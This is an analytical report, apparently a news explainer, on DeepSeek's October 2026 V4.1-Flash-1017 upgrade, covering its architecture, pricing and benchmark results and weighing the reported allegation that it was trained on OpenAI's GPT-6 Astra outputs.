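# DeepSeek's October 2026 upgrade of V4.1-Flash and the report that it was trained on GPT-6 Astra's outputs

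## DeepSeek, OpenAI and the models involved

On October 17, 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, an upgrade of a cheap language model launched five weeks earlier. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) lists gains in reasoning, coding, visual understanding and agent tasks, which take many steps and use tools such as a terminal or a browser. On October 28, the technology news site The Information reported in *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The report's sources were people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to a Reuters article in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*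 (2026). If those people are right, some of the upgrade's gains came from OpenAI's model rather than DeepSeek's own training, though "heavily" doesn't specify how much.

### The three companies

DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 for a low-cost chatbot that, as Muller (2026) recalled in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, sent shockwaves through the AI community. On April 24, 2026, it released a preview of its next major generation, V4, in two sizes, a larger Pro and a cheaper Flash. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means the company publishes their weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run the models without asking DeepSeek.

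OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, does not release the weights of its leading models. Customers buy a subscription or pay by the token to use the models through an API, a connection for software. A token is the unit of text that models read and write, often part of a word. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, so a Chinese rival charging a small fraction of its prices mattered to it commercially.

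Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, which compete with DeepSeek's among the top Chinese open-weight models. The second model named in The Information's article was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released the week before. On September 30, OpenAI had already accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. The company trained it in its largest training run to date, using more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI marketed Astra for the most demanding work: complex reasoning, coding, research, document creation and "computer use", in which the model operates ordinary programs through the screen much as a person would. It mainly promoted Astra's ability to take a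 complicated request through to a finished result.

Astra was also expensive. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, set the standard API price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anyone collecting Astra's answers in bulk had to pay mostly the output rate, or half of it if they could wait for batch processing.

It is slightly unclear when outsiders could first buy those answers. In its launch post, OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access that day and promised the API "over the coming days", but its *Changelog* (2026) dates Astra's API release to September 3. The API was certainly open by the following week, when OpenAI was advertising it to businesses. The uncertainty covers only a few days, but they fall in the week when DeepSeek launched the first V4.1-Flash.

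### The September version of V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek announced V4.1-Flash on September 10 as the smallest model in a new family. It has 552 billion parameters (weights), about twice as many as the V4-Flash it replaced, but uses only a small share of them at a time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report, gives the number used as about 8 billion for each token the model reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

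Two design choices produce those numbers. The first is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary network, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture of experts, most of each layer consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V4.1-Flash uses six of its 384 experts for each token, plus one shared expert that handles every token, according to the notes in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (vLLM is free software for running language models). The model can therefore store as much as a very large network while doing the arithmetic of a small one. This saves computation but not storage, because the router may pick any of the experts, so all of them have to be available. The second design choice is a lookup table of 196 billion additional parameters, which holds learned values for short runs of two to four tokens. Anyone who downloads the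 model needs room for roughly 750 billion parameters, far more than a home computer can handle.

The second choice explains why processing a prompt token takes half as much computation as generating a token. The network has 40 layers. When it processes a prompt, nearly all the tokens go through only the first 20, and the upper 20 get their information about distant parts of the text directly from layer 20's output. When it generates text, every token goes through all 40 layers.

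The model accepts text and images and answers in text. It can process up to one million tokens at once, about the length of several long novels. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. The company reported results level with closed frontier models on standard agent benchmarks, but acknowledged a gap on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge. It put the weights online under the MIT licence. The Next Web noted in *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* that this licence lets anyone download, modify and run them.

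#### Why the cache matters for agents

Most of the technical report is about the key-value cache. A language model uses the text so far to produce each new token. To avoid reprocessing that text each time, the system stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the cache. The cache grows with the length of the text, and for long texts it can fill the chips' fast memory and limit how many users a machine can serve.

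DeepSeek cut the main part of the cache to 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens takes 0.89 gigabytes, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. It did this by letting several layers share one set of stored results and by keeping most of the numbers at about four bits each. For conversations that are saved and resumed later, the cache shrinks further, to about an eighth of what V4-Flash needed. In these cases, the system discards the short-range part of the cache and rebuilds it approximately from the last stretch of text.

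Agents benefit most from caching, because an agent rereads its own history at every step. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of commands, files and results. The history grows to only 200,000 tokens, but the model has to read all the history so far at each step. Over the task it therefore takes in 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million input tokens, 98% of which it has already processed. At the full input price on OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the task would cost $101, excluding the model's output. With caching it would cost $12.40, because OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for cached text and $12.50 per million for adding new text to the cache. Rereading still accounts for four fifths of that total. This explains DeepSeek's interest in the cache. In the launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) wrote that charges for cached text "often account for a large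 share of agent costs".

DeepSeek passed on part of the saving. *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Doets, 2026) reports that the September version cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours, and twice that at peak. Astra's list price was about 67 times as high for input and 83 times as high for output off-peak, and half those multiples at peak. *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, mentions charges as low as a fraction of a cent per million tokens, which can only refer to cached input. Shares in two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, fell more than 8% that day.

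On September 14 DeepSeek also began sending all requests for V4-Pro, its flagship, to V4.1-Flash as a stopgap until V4.1-Pro was ready. The cheap model had become the company's main one, so the October upgrade changed nearly everything DeepSeek sold.

### What distillation means

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose an experienced employee at an insurance office answers difficult complaints unusually well. A new colleague gets a folder with a thousand complaints and her replies, and practises until his replies resemble hers. He never learns what she was thinking, and he may do badly on a kind of complaint that isn't in the folder. But he gets good much faster than he would have by trial and error, and putting the folder together took far less work than gaining her twenty years of experience.

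Training on Astra's answers makes a developer's own model behave more like Astra on the kinds of tasks the answers covered, but that model still has its own architecture and earlier training. Copying Astra's weights would reproduce Astra itself, including whatever its answers never revealed. The October 28 report concerns only answers.

A company that buys access to Astra does not receive everything that could help it train another model. For each token it writes, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities are more useful for training than the chosen token alone. According to OpenAI's changelog, Astra does not support log probabilities, so customers receive only text. OpenAI also does not show them the full reasoning that Astra writes before its answer.

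The two acts are easy to confuse because both are called "borrowing". Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, pointed out that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, and concluded that the borrowing went both ways. That is true commercially, but those developers were using weights that Chinese companies had published for others to build on, and OpenAI has published nothing of Astra for that purpose.

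Distillation is a legitimate technique that companies routinely use on their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a voice model it describes as distilled in its changelog, and DeepSeek names a form of distillation as a standard step in training V4.1-Flash. The dispute is about training on a competitor's model without permission.

### From September 3 to October 28

| Date (2026) | Days after Astra's release | Event |
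|---|---|---|
| September 3 | 0 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 10 | 7 | DeepSeek launches the September version of V4.1-Flash |
| September 14 | 11 | DeepSeek starts sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash |
| September 22 | 19 | OpenAI releases the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| September 29 | 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol, also cheaper than Astra |
| September 30 | 27 | OpenAI accuses Moonshot of distillation |
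| October 17 | 44 | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash-1017 |
| Week before October 28 | about 46 to 52 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| October 28 | 55 | The Information publishes its report |

The September version came out only a week after Astra, and vLLM dates its weights a day earlier, to September 9. DeepSeek could hardly have collected Astra's answers in quantity, trained on them, tested the result and prepared a release in six days. Unless DeepSeek had access to Astra before the public did, which nobody has reported, Astra contributed little or nothing to that model. The September version is therefore a useful baseline for judging Astra's influence on the October upgrade. It may not be free of influence from OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 models, which had been on sale since July 9, because the dates don't rule out that DeepSeek trained on their outputs.

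The October upgrade came 37 days after the September version and 44 days after Astra, so DeepSeek had around six weeks in which it could have bought answers and trained on them. That is long enough to make the allegation possible, but the timing does not make it likely, because DeepSeek has updated models this quickly before. The list of releases beside the October 17 note by DeepSeek (2026) shows an update to V3.1 after 32 days, in September 2025. Other updates took longer: 128 days for R1, its first well-known reasoning model, and 98 for V4-Flash. The V4-Flash update, on July 31, is the closest precedent. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes it as a new round of fine-tuning on an unchanged architecture, which lifted the small model past the larger V4-Pro on independent tests. This was five weeks before Astra's release, so DeepSeek had already achieved a large jump from further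 training alone, without Astra.

The accusation of September 30 concerns a distillation campaign that began in July, and OpenAI traced a significant part of it to individuals linked to Moonshot, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The campaign started well before Astra was on sale, and OpenAI did not link it to DeepSeek.

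## What the October 17 upgrade changed and how well the model performs

The upgrade replaced V4.1-Flash's weights. According to the notes in vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, V4.1-Flash-1017 has the same architecture, configuration file, prompt format and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) as the September version. After downloading roughly 511 gigabytes of weights, anyone already running the September version can start the new one by changing the model name in the command they already use.

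DeepSeek added no layers, experts or memory, so unless it also changed how it ran the tests, the higher scores came from further training. That training could have used DeepSeek's own tasks, Astra's answers or both.

DeepSeek claimed "substantial improvements across benchmarks" for the release in its *Change Log* (2026), but called it "a minor update" in its technical documentation, as 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek更新模型了，还对外开放了搜索引擎* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both descriptions are fair, because some of the scores changed a lot even though little changed in the engineering.

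Customers got the new version automatically. The API model name deepseek-flash now points to it, and DeepSeek switched its website and app over at the same time. The price per token stayed the same. The upgrade did not affect V4-Pro customers. DeepSeek had announced that it would send their requests to V4.1-Flash from September 14, but it dropped that plan in response to user demand and kept selling V4-Pro through the API.

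In its English announcement, DeepSeek claimed higher scores, faster task completion and shorter outputs. The last two claims overlap a good deal. The architecture is the same, so each token takes about as much computation as before, and on the same hardware the model can finish sooner mainly by writing fewer tokens or taking fewer steps. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Rolls Out Faster, Cheaper AI Model, Opens Search Tools to Developers* (2026) describes a model that costs less to use, but the price per token is unchanged, so a task gets cheaper only if the model uses fewer tokens on it.

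### Wish-driven programming

DeepSeek titled the announcement "Wish-Driven Programming Made Real". The phrase translates a Chinese expression for programming by making a wish, in which the user briefly describes a finished product and the model builds the whole thing. Someone making a racing game with a coding agent would normally ask for a car, then a track, then better steering, and try out the result after each request. With wish-driven programming, they would get the whole game from a single request.

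In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the Chinese announcement, the company showed four projects that it said the model had built from short prompts, with little reference material and very few exchanges with the user:

- a 3D model of the Forbidden City in Beijing
- a racing game that runs in a web browser
- a recreation of the puzzle game Portal 2 in Godot, a free game engine
- "Valley of Ages", a 3D scene that runs from prehistoric times to the present

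The model worked inside DeepSeek Harness, the software that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. DeepSeek credits the improvement to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which the model gives feedback on its own attempts.

The clips are weak evidence of how reliably the model does this, because DeepSeek chose them and didn't say how many attempts failed. A few seconds of a racing game also can't show whether the game still works after ten minutes. Early users were impressed, though. 刘 mentions one who found the model's 3D gummy bear as good as a leading foreign model's, and others whose web animations came close to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These reports are also anecdotes, but DeepSeek didn't select them.

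### Search and Fetch

On the same day, DeepSeek opened its own search engine to outside developers through two interfaces. Search returns results for a query, and Fetch retrieves the contents of a page. Each costs $0.75 per 1,000 calls, or 5 yuan in China. DeepSeek says the engine indexes hundreds of billions of web pages and handles hundreds of millions of requests a day.

These are separate services, so they don't explain the model's higher scores on tests taken without tools. They matter for agents, which often need to look things up. DeepSeek customers using DeepSeek Harness, Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex could already use the search engine without a separate charge, but DeepSeek began billing them for it at the end of October.

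### DeepSeek's scores before and after

DeepSeek published October scores on 11 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), 10 of which also have a September score. The last column below shows what share of the gap between the September score and a perfect score the upgrade closed.

| Test | What the model has to do | September | October | Distance to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands in a terminal | 31.2 | 42.3 | 16% |
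| ProgramBench | Rebuild an existing program without its source code | 20.3 | 29.1 | 11% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer expert-level academic questions from many fields | 36.8 | 42.6 | 9% |
| Automation-Bench | Carry out business processes across office software | 54.8 | 60.5 | 13% |
| Chartography, with tools | Answer questions about charts | 78.9 | 83.0 | 19% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional tasks as an agent | 31.8 | 35.4 | 5% |
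| BabyVision, with tools | Solve basic visual puzzles | 89.6 | 92.5 | 28% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete software engineering tasks | 74.2 | 77.0 | 11% |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Write a whole code library from a written description | 65.4 | 68.2 | 8% |
| ZeroBench, with tools | Answer very hard questions about images | 49.0 | 51.0 | 4% |

All ten scores rose, with Terminal-Bench 4.0 gaining the most points. Comparing gains in points can be misleading, because a model that already does well has less room to improve. The gains of 2.8 points on DeepSWE and 8.8 on ProgramBench each closed about 11% of the gap to a perfect score. ZeroBench has only 100 main questions, so its gain amounts to two more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

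ProgramBench and NL2Repo-Bench are the benchmarks in the table that come closest to measuring wish-driven programming, since both require a complete piece of software. Those scores also rose, but with a ProgramBench score of 29.1, the model is still far from reliably producing the software a user wishes for.

The upgrade brought V4.1-Flash level with V4-Pro, DeepSeek's larger model, on Humanity's Last Exam. V4-Pro had scored 42.7 without tools in August, and the September version of V4.1-Flash scored well below that.

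#### How far to trust the comparison

DeepSeek's October results leave out nine tests that it had reported for the September version, including all three cybersecurity tests, the mathematics test and the competitive programming rating. It may have dropped two of the nine, GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, because the September version had already scored above 90 on them, which left little room for improvement. The model improved on all ten tests that DeepSeek reported in October, but DeepSeek chose those tests, and the model could still have stayed the same or got worse on others.

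The choice of harness can also affect a score. In October, DeepSeek ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Claude Code and DeepSWE in Mini-SWE-V2, a simple harness for coding tasks. Its change log doesn't include the harness used for the September scores, so a change of harness may explain part of the difference. The Claude Code result is still somewhat reassuring, because it was the largest gain in the table and came in a competitor's harness. That harness was not among those DeepSeek had specially tuned the new version for, which were DeepSeek Harness and Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy.

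Users can set the model's reasoning effort from 1 to 100. According to vLLM, DeepSeek got its published scores at 100, with at least 256,000 tokens of output allowed. The company noted in its technical report that settings between 60 and 80 keep most of the accuracy with well under half the tokens. The "high" setting means 75 on DeepSeek's own API but 50 on a copy running in vLLM, so someone who tested both at "high" could wrongly conclude that the downloadable weights were worse.

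#### The chart with Astra

DeepSeek's announcement also includes a chart of DeepSWE scores against cost per task. In it, V4.1-Flash-1017 has a higher Pass@1 score than Astra, meaning it completes a larger share of tasks on the first attempt. DeepSeek also has an obvious advantage on cost, since Astra's tokens cost dozens of times as much.

The chart is weak evidence that DeepSeek's model is better at programming overall. The leading models' DeepSWE scores were already close before the upgrade. The Next Web reported 74.2 for the September version, 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The caption also gives the harness, mini-swe-v2, only for DeepSeek's model. If Astra used the same harness, the comparison was fair in that respect, but the harness may have lowered Astra's score if OpenAI trained it to work with richer tools.

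### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, combines the results of ten tests into its Intelligence Index. Its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives the upgraded model a score of 45 on version 4.3.2 of the index, second among 121 large open-weight models. The September version scored 40, according to an Artificial Analysis post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026).

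The quoted post gives no version number for the 40, and scores can differ greatly between versions. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* gives DeepSeek's older and weaker July model a score of 50, but on version 4.1, which used a different set of nine tests. Comparing that 50 with the 45 would wrongly suggest that DeepSeek's models had got worse. Scores from version 5, which came later, aren't comparable with the 45 either. The September score of 40 must come from a version after 4.1, since it was the best result of any DeepSeek model at the time. It is unclear whether that version was exactly 4.3.2, so the gain of five points is approximate.

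The size of the increase is plausible, however. The index includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, Humanity's Last Exam and a variant of Automation-Bench, on which DeepSeek reported gains of 11.1, 5.8 and 5.7 points respectively. If all ten tests counted equally and Artificial Analysis measured the same gains, those three would raise the index by about 2.3 points. Modest gains on the other seven would account for the rest.

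Arena, a platform that ranks models by their performance for real users, published results on October 20. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash-1017 came first among open models in two of its rankings, Agent Arena and Code Arena: WebDev, and eleventh overall, so the ten models above it must have been closed. Arena drew on 7,498 sessions, and the model led open models in confirmed task success, user feedback, reliability with terminal commands and following users' steering. DoNews notes that software wrote the brief, so its details should be read with some caution.

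The Arena result is a useful addition to the benchmarks because developers can train toward a well-known benchmark, deliberately or not, but it is harder to prepare for whatever thousands of users ask. The ranking measures how good the model is, but it has no score for the September version, so it can't show how much the upgrade improved the model.

### Are the outputs really shorter?

V4.1-Flash-1017 produced 210 million output tokens when Artificial Analysis ran it through the index, 50% more than the median of 140 million for comparable models. Artificial Analysis calls the model "very verbose". At DeepSeek's peak price, 210 million output tokens would cost $252, compared with $168 for 140 million.

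This does not contradict DeepSeek, which claimed only that the outputs were shorter than the September version's. Testing that claim would require a count for the September version on the same ten tests at the same effort setting. The July model's count is also 210 million, but it comes from the older set of nine tests, so it can't be used for this comparison. For now, the only evidence for shorter outputs is DeepSeek's own statement. Artificial Analysis tested the model at maximum effort, and a user who chose a lower setting would probably see a larger reduction than any from the upgrade.

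The model's speed makes up for much of its wordiness. Artificial Analysis measured 230 tokens per second, against a median of 78. A 100,000-token answer would take a little over seven minutes, compared with 21 at the median speed. Even if V4.1-Flash-1017 writes 1.5 times as much as the median model, it finishes in about half the time.

### What an agent task costs

The September prices still applied after the upgrade. DeepSeek charged $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output off-peak, and double those rates at peak. Cached input cost $0.003 per million tokens off-peak, according to Franzen (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

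In the earlier example of a 100-step task, the model reads 200,000 new tokens and rereads 9.9 million cached ones. Suppose it also writes 1,000 tokens per step, or 100,000 in total.

| | Tokens | Peak | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 9.9 million | $0.059 | $0.030 |
| New input | 0.2 million | $0.060 | $0.030 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $0.120 | $0.060 |
| Total | 10.2 million | $0.24 | $0.12 |

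With the same token counts, Astra would cost $17.40 at its standard prices, about 73 times DeepSeek's peak price and 145 times its off-peak price. In practice, the two models would use different numbers of tokens. If Astra needed half as many steps, its history would also stay shorter, so the gap would shrink considerably but still be very large.

Output is only 1% of the tokens in this example but half of DeepSeek's bill, because cached text is so cheap. If the upgraded model wrote a fifth less, the bill would fall by about a tenth. Adding 20 searches and 20 page fetches would raise the bill by $0.03, a quarter of the off-peak total.

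Measured costs are of the same order. Artificial Analysis found an average of $0.26 per task on its index at peak prices, which would be $0.13 off-peak, and DoNews gives Arena's median as about $0.18. V4.1-Flash-1017 is far cheaper than Astra, but many open models cost less per task. Its $0.26 average places it 21st of the 43 large open-weight models that Artificial Analysis ranked by cost.

### Where it still trails

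DeepSeek compared the upgraded model with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. 刘 lists four tests on which the upgraded model scored highest: DeepSWE, Automation-Bench, Agents' Last Exam and Apex Bench, a test for agents that work with images as well as text.

The clearest gaps are in academic knowledge and in rebuilding programs. Opus 5 scored 56.3 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools in DeepSeek's September table, and the upgrade cut V4.1-Flash's gap from 19.5 points to 13.7. On ProgramBench, where Opus 5 scored 37.0, the gap fell from 16.7 points to 7.9. The September version also trailed both American models on Terminal-Bench 3.0, one of the tests DeepSeek left out in October.

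Those comparisons make DeepSeek's model look somewhat more competitive than it was, because Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were no longer their makers' newest models. By October 17, OpenAI was selling Astra and other GPT-6 models, and users were already comparing DeepSeek's work with Opus 5.5. Apart from the DeepSWE chart, Arena's overall ranking better shows how far DeepSeek's model was behind the leading closed models, ten of which ranked above it.

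DeepSeek has not announced a successor in its change log. The latest entry, from November 13, lists new services for the existing model, including web search with citations, file reading, speech and an optional safety check. In its September announcement, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company promised a larger model, V4.1-Pro, but that model does not appear in the change log.

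## The case that DeepSeek trained on GPT-6 Astra's outputs

DeepSeek got its October scores through further training, and the release doesn't rule out that some of the training data came from Astra. The claim that it did comes from a single news article. DeepSeek's alleged past use of other companies' models makes the claim more believable, and the timing and a reported rush by Chinese labs to use Astra make it slightly more so.

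### What The Information reported

Only the opening lines of The Information's October 28 article are outside the paywall, and most people know the rest from a short Reuters summary. The opening describes strong demand for Astra and calls Chinese labs that want to extract its capabilities a "growing customer base". The main claim, as summarized by Reuters in Deccan Chronicle, is that DeepSeek and Moonshot "relied heavily" on Astra's outputs to train their latest models, and that V4.1-Flash-1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro "benefited from distilling Astra".

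The second part is weaker than the first. A model can benefit from a small amount of good data, but heavy reliance suggests the company would have struggled to get the same result without it. Neither phrase comes with a number, and the public accounts don't specify what kind of output the companies used or at which stage of training they used it.

"Heavily" could refer to Astra's share of the training data or to its share of the improvement, and these can be very different. Suppose, using invented figures, that DeepSeek trained the upgrade on 10 million examples and that 300,000 of them, or 3%, came from Astra. If those were hard terminal tasks that DeepSeek's own model kept failing, they might account for much of the 11-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and an engineer on the project could fairly call the reliance heavy. The reported wording fits this case as well as it fits one where Astra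 wrote most of the data.

"Outputs" is also a broad term that could mean finished answers, records of whole agent tasks, practice tasks that Astra wrote, or grades that Astra gave to another model's work. The difference matters because DeepSeek credits its progress in building software to reinforcement learning in which the model gives feedback on its own attempts. That explanation leaves out something important if DeepSeek trained the model to imitate programs that Astra had written, but DeepSeek and The Information could both be right if Astra only wrote some of the practice tasks.

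Any material from Astra most likely went into post-training. DeepSeek kept the same architecture and released the new weights 37 days after the old ones, so it probably didn't repeat the initial training on 45 trillion tokens.

### How the claim changed as it spread

Some later coverage made the report sound more certain than it was. An October 29 story on the Thai news site RYT9 credits The Information and includes the word "heavily", but doesn't mention that the information came from unnamed people. Antonelli (2026) went further, stating as fact in the Portuguese headline, *IAs chinesas usaram dados do GPT-6 Astra para treinar modelos*, that Chinese AIs used data from Astra to train models.

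IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) uses harsher language, referring to "copying" and "distillation attacks" in its full headline. It is also more careful, with a subheading cautioning that the allegations "remain unverified by publicly available technical evidence".

These stories all repeat the same article, so for judging whether the claim is true they count as one piece of evidence.

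### What the sources could know

The best evidence in the article is that more than one person with direct knowledge spoke to its reporters. These sources also named a specific version of a DeepSeek model. That is riskier than saying only that DeepSeek distils American models, because DeepSeek knows exactly what went into that version and could dispute the claim in detail.

For the claim to be true, DeepSeek must have obtained Astra's outputs and then trained V4.1-Flash-1017 on them. Few people are in a position to know both:

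- An engineer on DeepSeek's training team could know both.
- Someone who sold DeepSeek access to Astra would know only that it had obtained the outputs.
- An OpenAI employee might see requests that appeared to come from DeepSeek, but couldn't see what happened to the answers afterwards.

"Direct knowledge of the matter" could describe any of these people, but their motives would differ. With a share sale approaching, OpenAI's employees had a reason to attribute a cheaper rival's progress to OpenAI's own work. A DeepSeek engineer would have had much less reason to invent the story.

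The reporters presumably know who their sources are and considered how far to trust them before publishing. Readers can't judge the sources themselves, and they have no documents, account records or test results to check. None of the three companies had commented when the story appeared. The report is therefore decent evidence that DeepSeek used Astra in some way, but much weaker evidence of how much that mattered.

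### Anthropic's allegations against DeepSeek

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, twice accused DeepSeek in 2026 of distilling them. Those accusations make the anonymous report about GPT-6 Astra easier to believe.

The first accusation came on February 23, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's response) in violation of Anthropic's terms. DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000, about 1%. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

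Some of those exchanges were requests for Claude to reason through various tasks, and others were requests for versions of politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship. In a third group, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek used Astra in the same way, V4.1-Flash-1017 could have learned a lot from Astra without being trained on any of its answers to users' questions.

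The second accusation came in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, about 80 times the February figure. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek was seeking Claude Opus's reasoning, and that it had passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them and collected the exchanges for training.

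The table gives Anthropic's counts for the companies it named. All the totals are minimums.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | | |
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
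| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is small compared with Alibaba's, but it covers only two weeks. DeepSeek's daily average is the second highest, at more than three times Moonshot's. That comparison assumes that Moonshot and Alibaba were active for the whole three months, and Anthropic may have observed DeepSeek during two unusually busy weeks.

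#### How much the record counts for

Outsiders can't check these numbers, because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying data. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and in the February post it used the allegations to argue for American limits on chip exports to China. But it said it was highly confident about which companies ran the campaigns, and it gave details that would be embarrassing to get wrong.

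Others have reached similar conclusions. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but called distillation far from the only factor. In September, Caixin Global (2026) covered a report in which government agencies accused DeepSeek of running an organised distillation campaign since late 2024 to train R1. Toner and the agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them, so their views add less than independent views would. As far as Caixin's coverage shows, no court has tested the evidence. A Chinese compliance specialist told the outlet that the American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

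Even if every allegation is true, the record is stronger evidence that DeepSeek trained on Claude's outputs than on Astra's. If DeepSeek collected 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in July, it would still have had them in September and October and could have used them in the upgrade. Some of the gains would then have come from an American model other than Astra. So the record makes it considerably more likely that DeepSeek trained on some competitor's outputs, but only somewhat more likely that it trained on Astra's.

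### OpenAI's September 30 post

OpenAI's public accusation was narrower than some coverage suggested. RYT9 describes connections between the campaign that began in July and people associated with Moonshot, while Ruberry wrote of an accusation against Moonshot itself.

The post makes The Information's claim about Moonshot more credible, though the campaign must have begun with models older than Astra. It gives much less support to the claim about DeepSeek. If anything, DeepSeek's absence from the accusation counts slightly against that claim, since OpenAI was clearly looking for distillers and was willing to point to a Chinese competitor.

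But there are ordinary explanations for the absence. Astra had been on sale for only 27 days, and tracing a campaign to a company takes time. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs often get access through intermediaries, which makes it harder to tell who ends up with the answers. And DeepSeek could have collected most of its material in October.

### Motive and opportunity

DeepSeek had a reason to want Astra's outputs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that export controls on advanced chips had left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power. Training on a stronger model's answers can replace some of the trial and error that would otherwise use up a lab's computing power. But every Chinese developer has this motive, so it doesn't single out DeepSeek.

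The 44 days between Astra's release and the upgrade also gave DeepSeek enough time to collect Astra's outputs and train on them. At the daily rate that Anthropic alleged for July, DeepSeek could have collected another 12 million exchanges in two weeks, which would have left about a month for training and testing. Labs can quickly switch their collection to a new model. Anthropic said in February that MiniMax, during its campaign, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

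All of this shows that DeepSeek could have trained on Astra's outputs. But the timing would look much the same if it had never used Astra, because OpenAI was releasing models so often. The upgrade also came 25 days after GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and 18 days after GPT-6.1 Sol. An update in almost any week that autumn would have come less than two months after a new OpenAI model.

### The reported move from Claude to Astra

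Anthropic's reported progress against distillation makes the timing more interesting. On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that the company's new defences had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a more precise version, in which the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The two ranges are the same, since a cut of 90 to 99 percent leaves distillers with 10 to 100 of every 1,000 reasoning tokens they used to get.

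If the same cut applied to the 12.1 million exchanges DeepSeek allegedly made in a fortnight, roughly 121,000 to 1.2 million would remain. The lower figure is close to DeepSeek's total in the February allegations.

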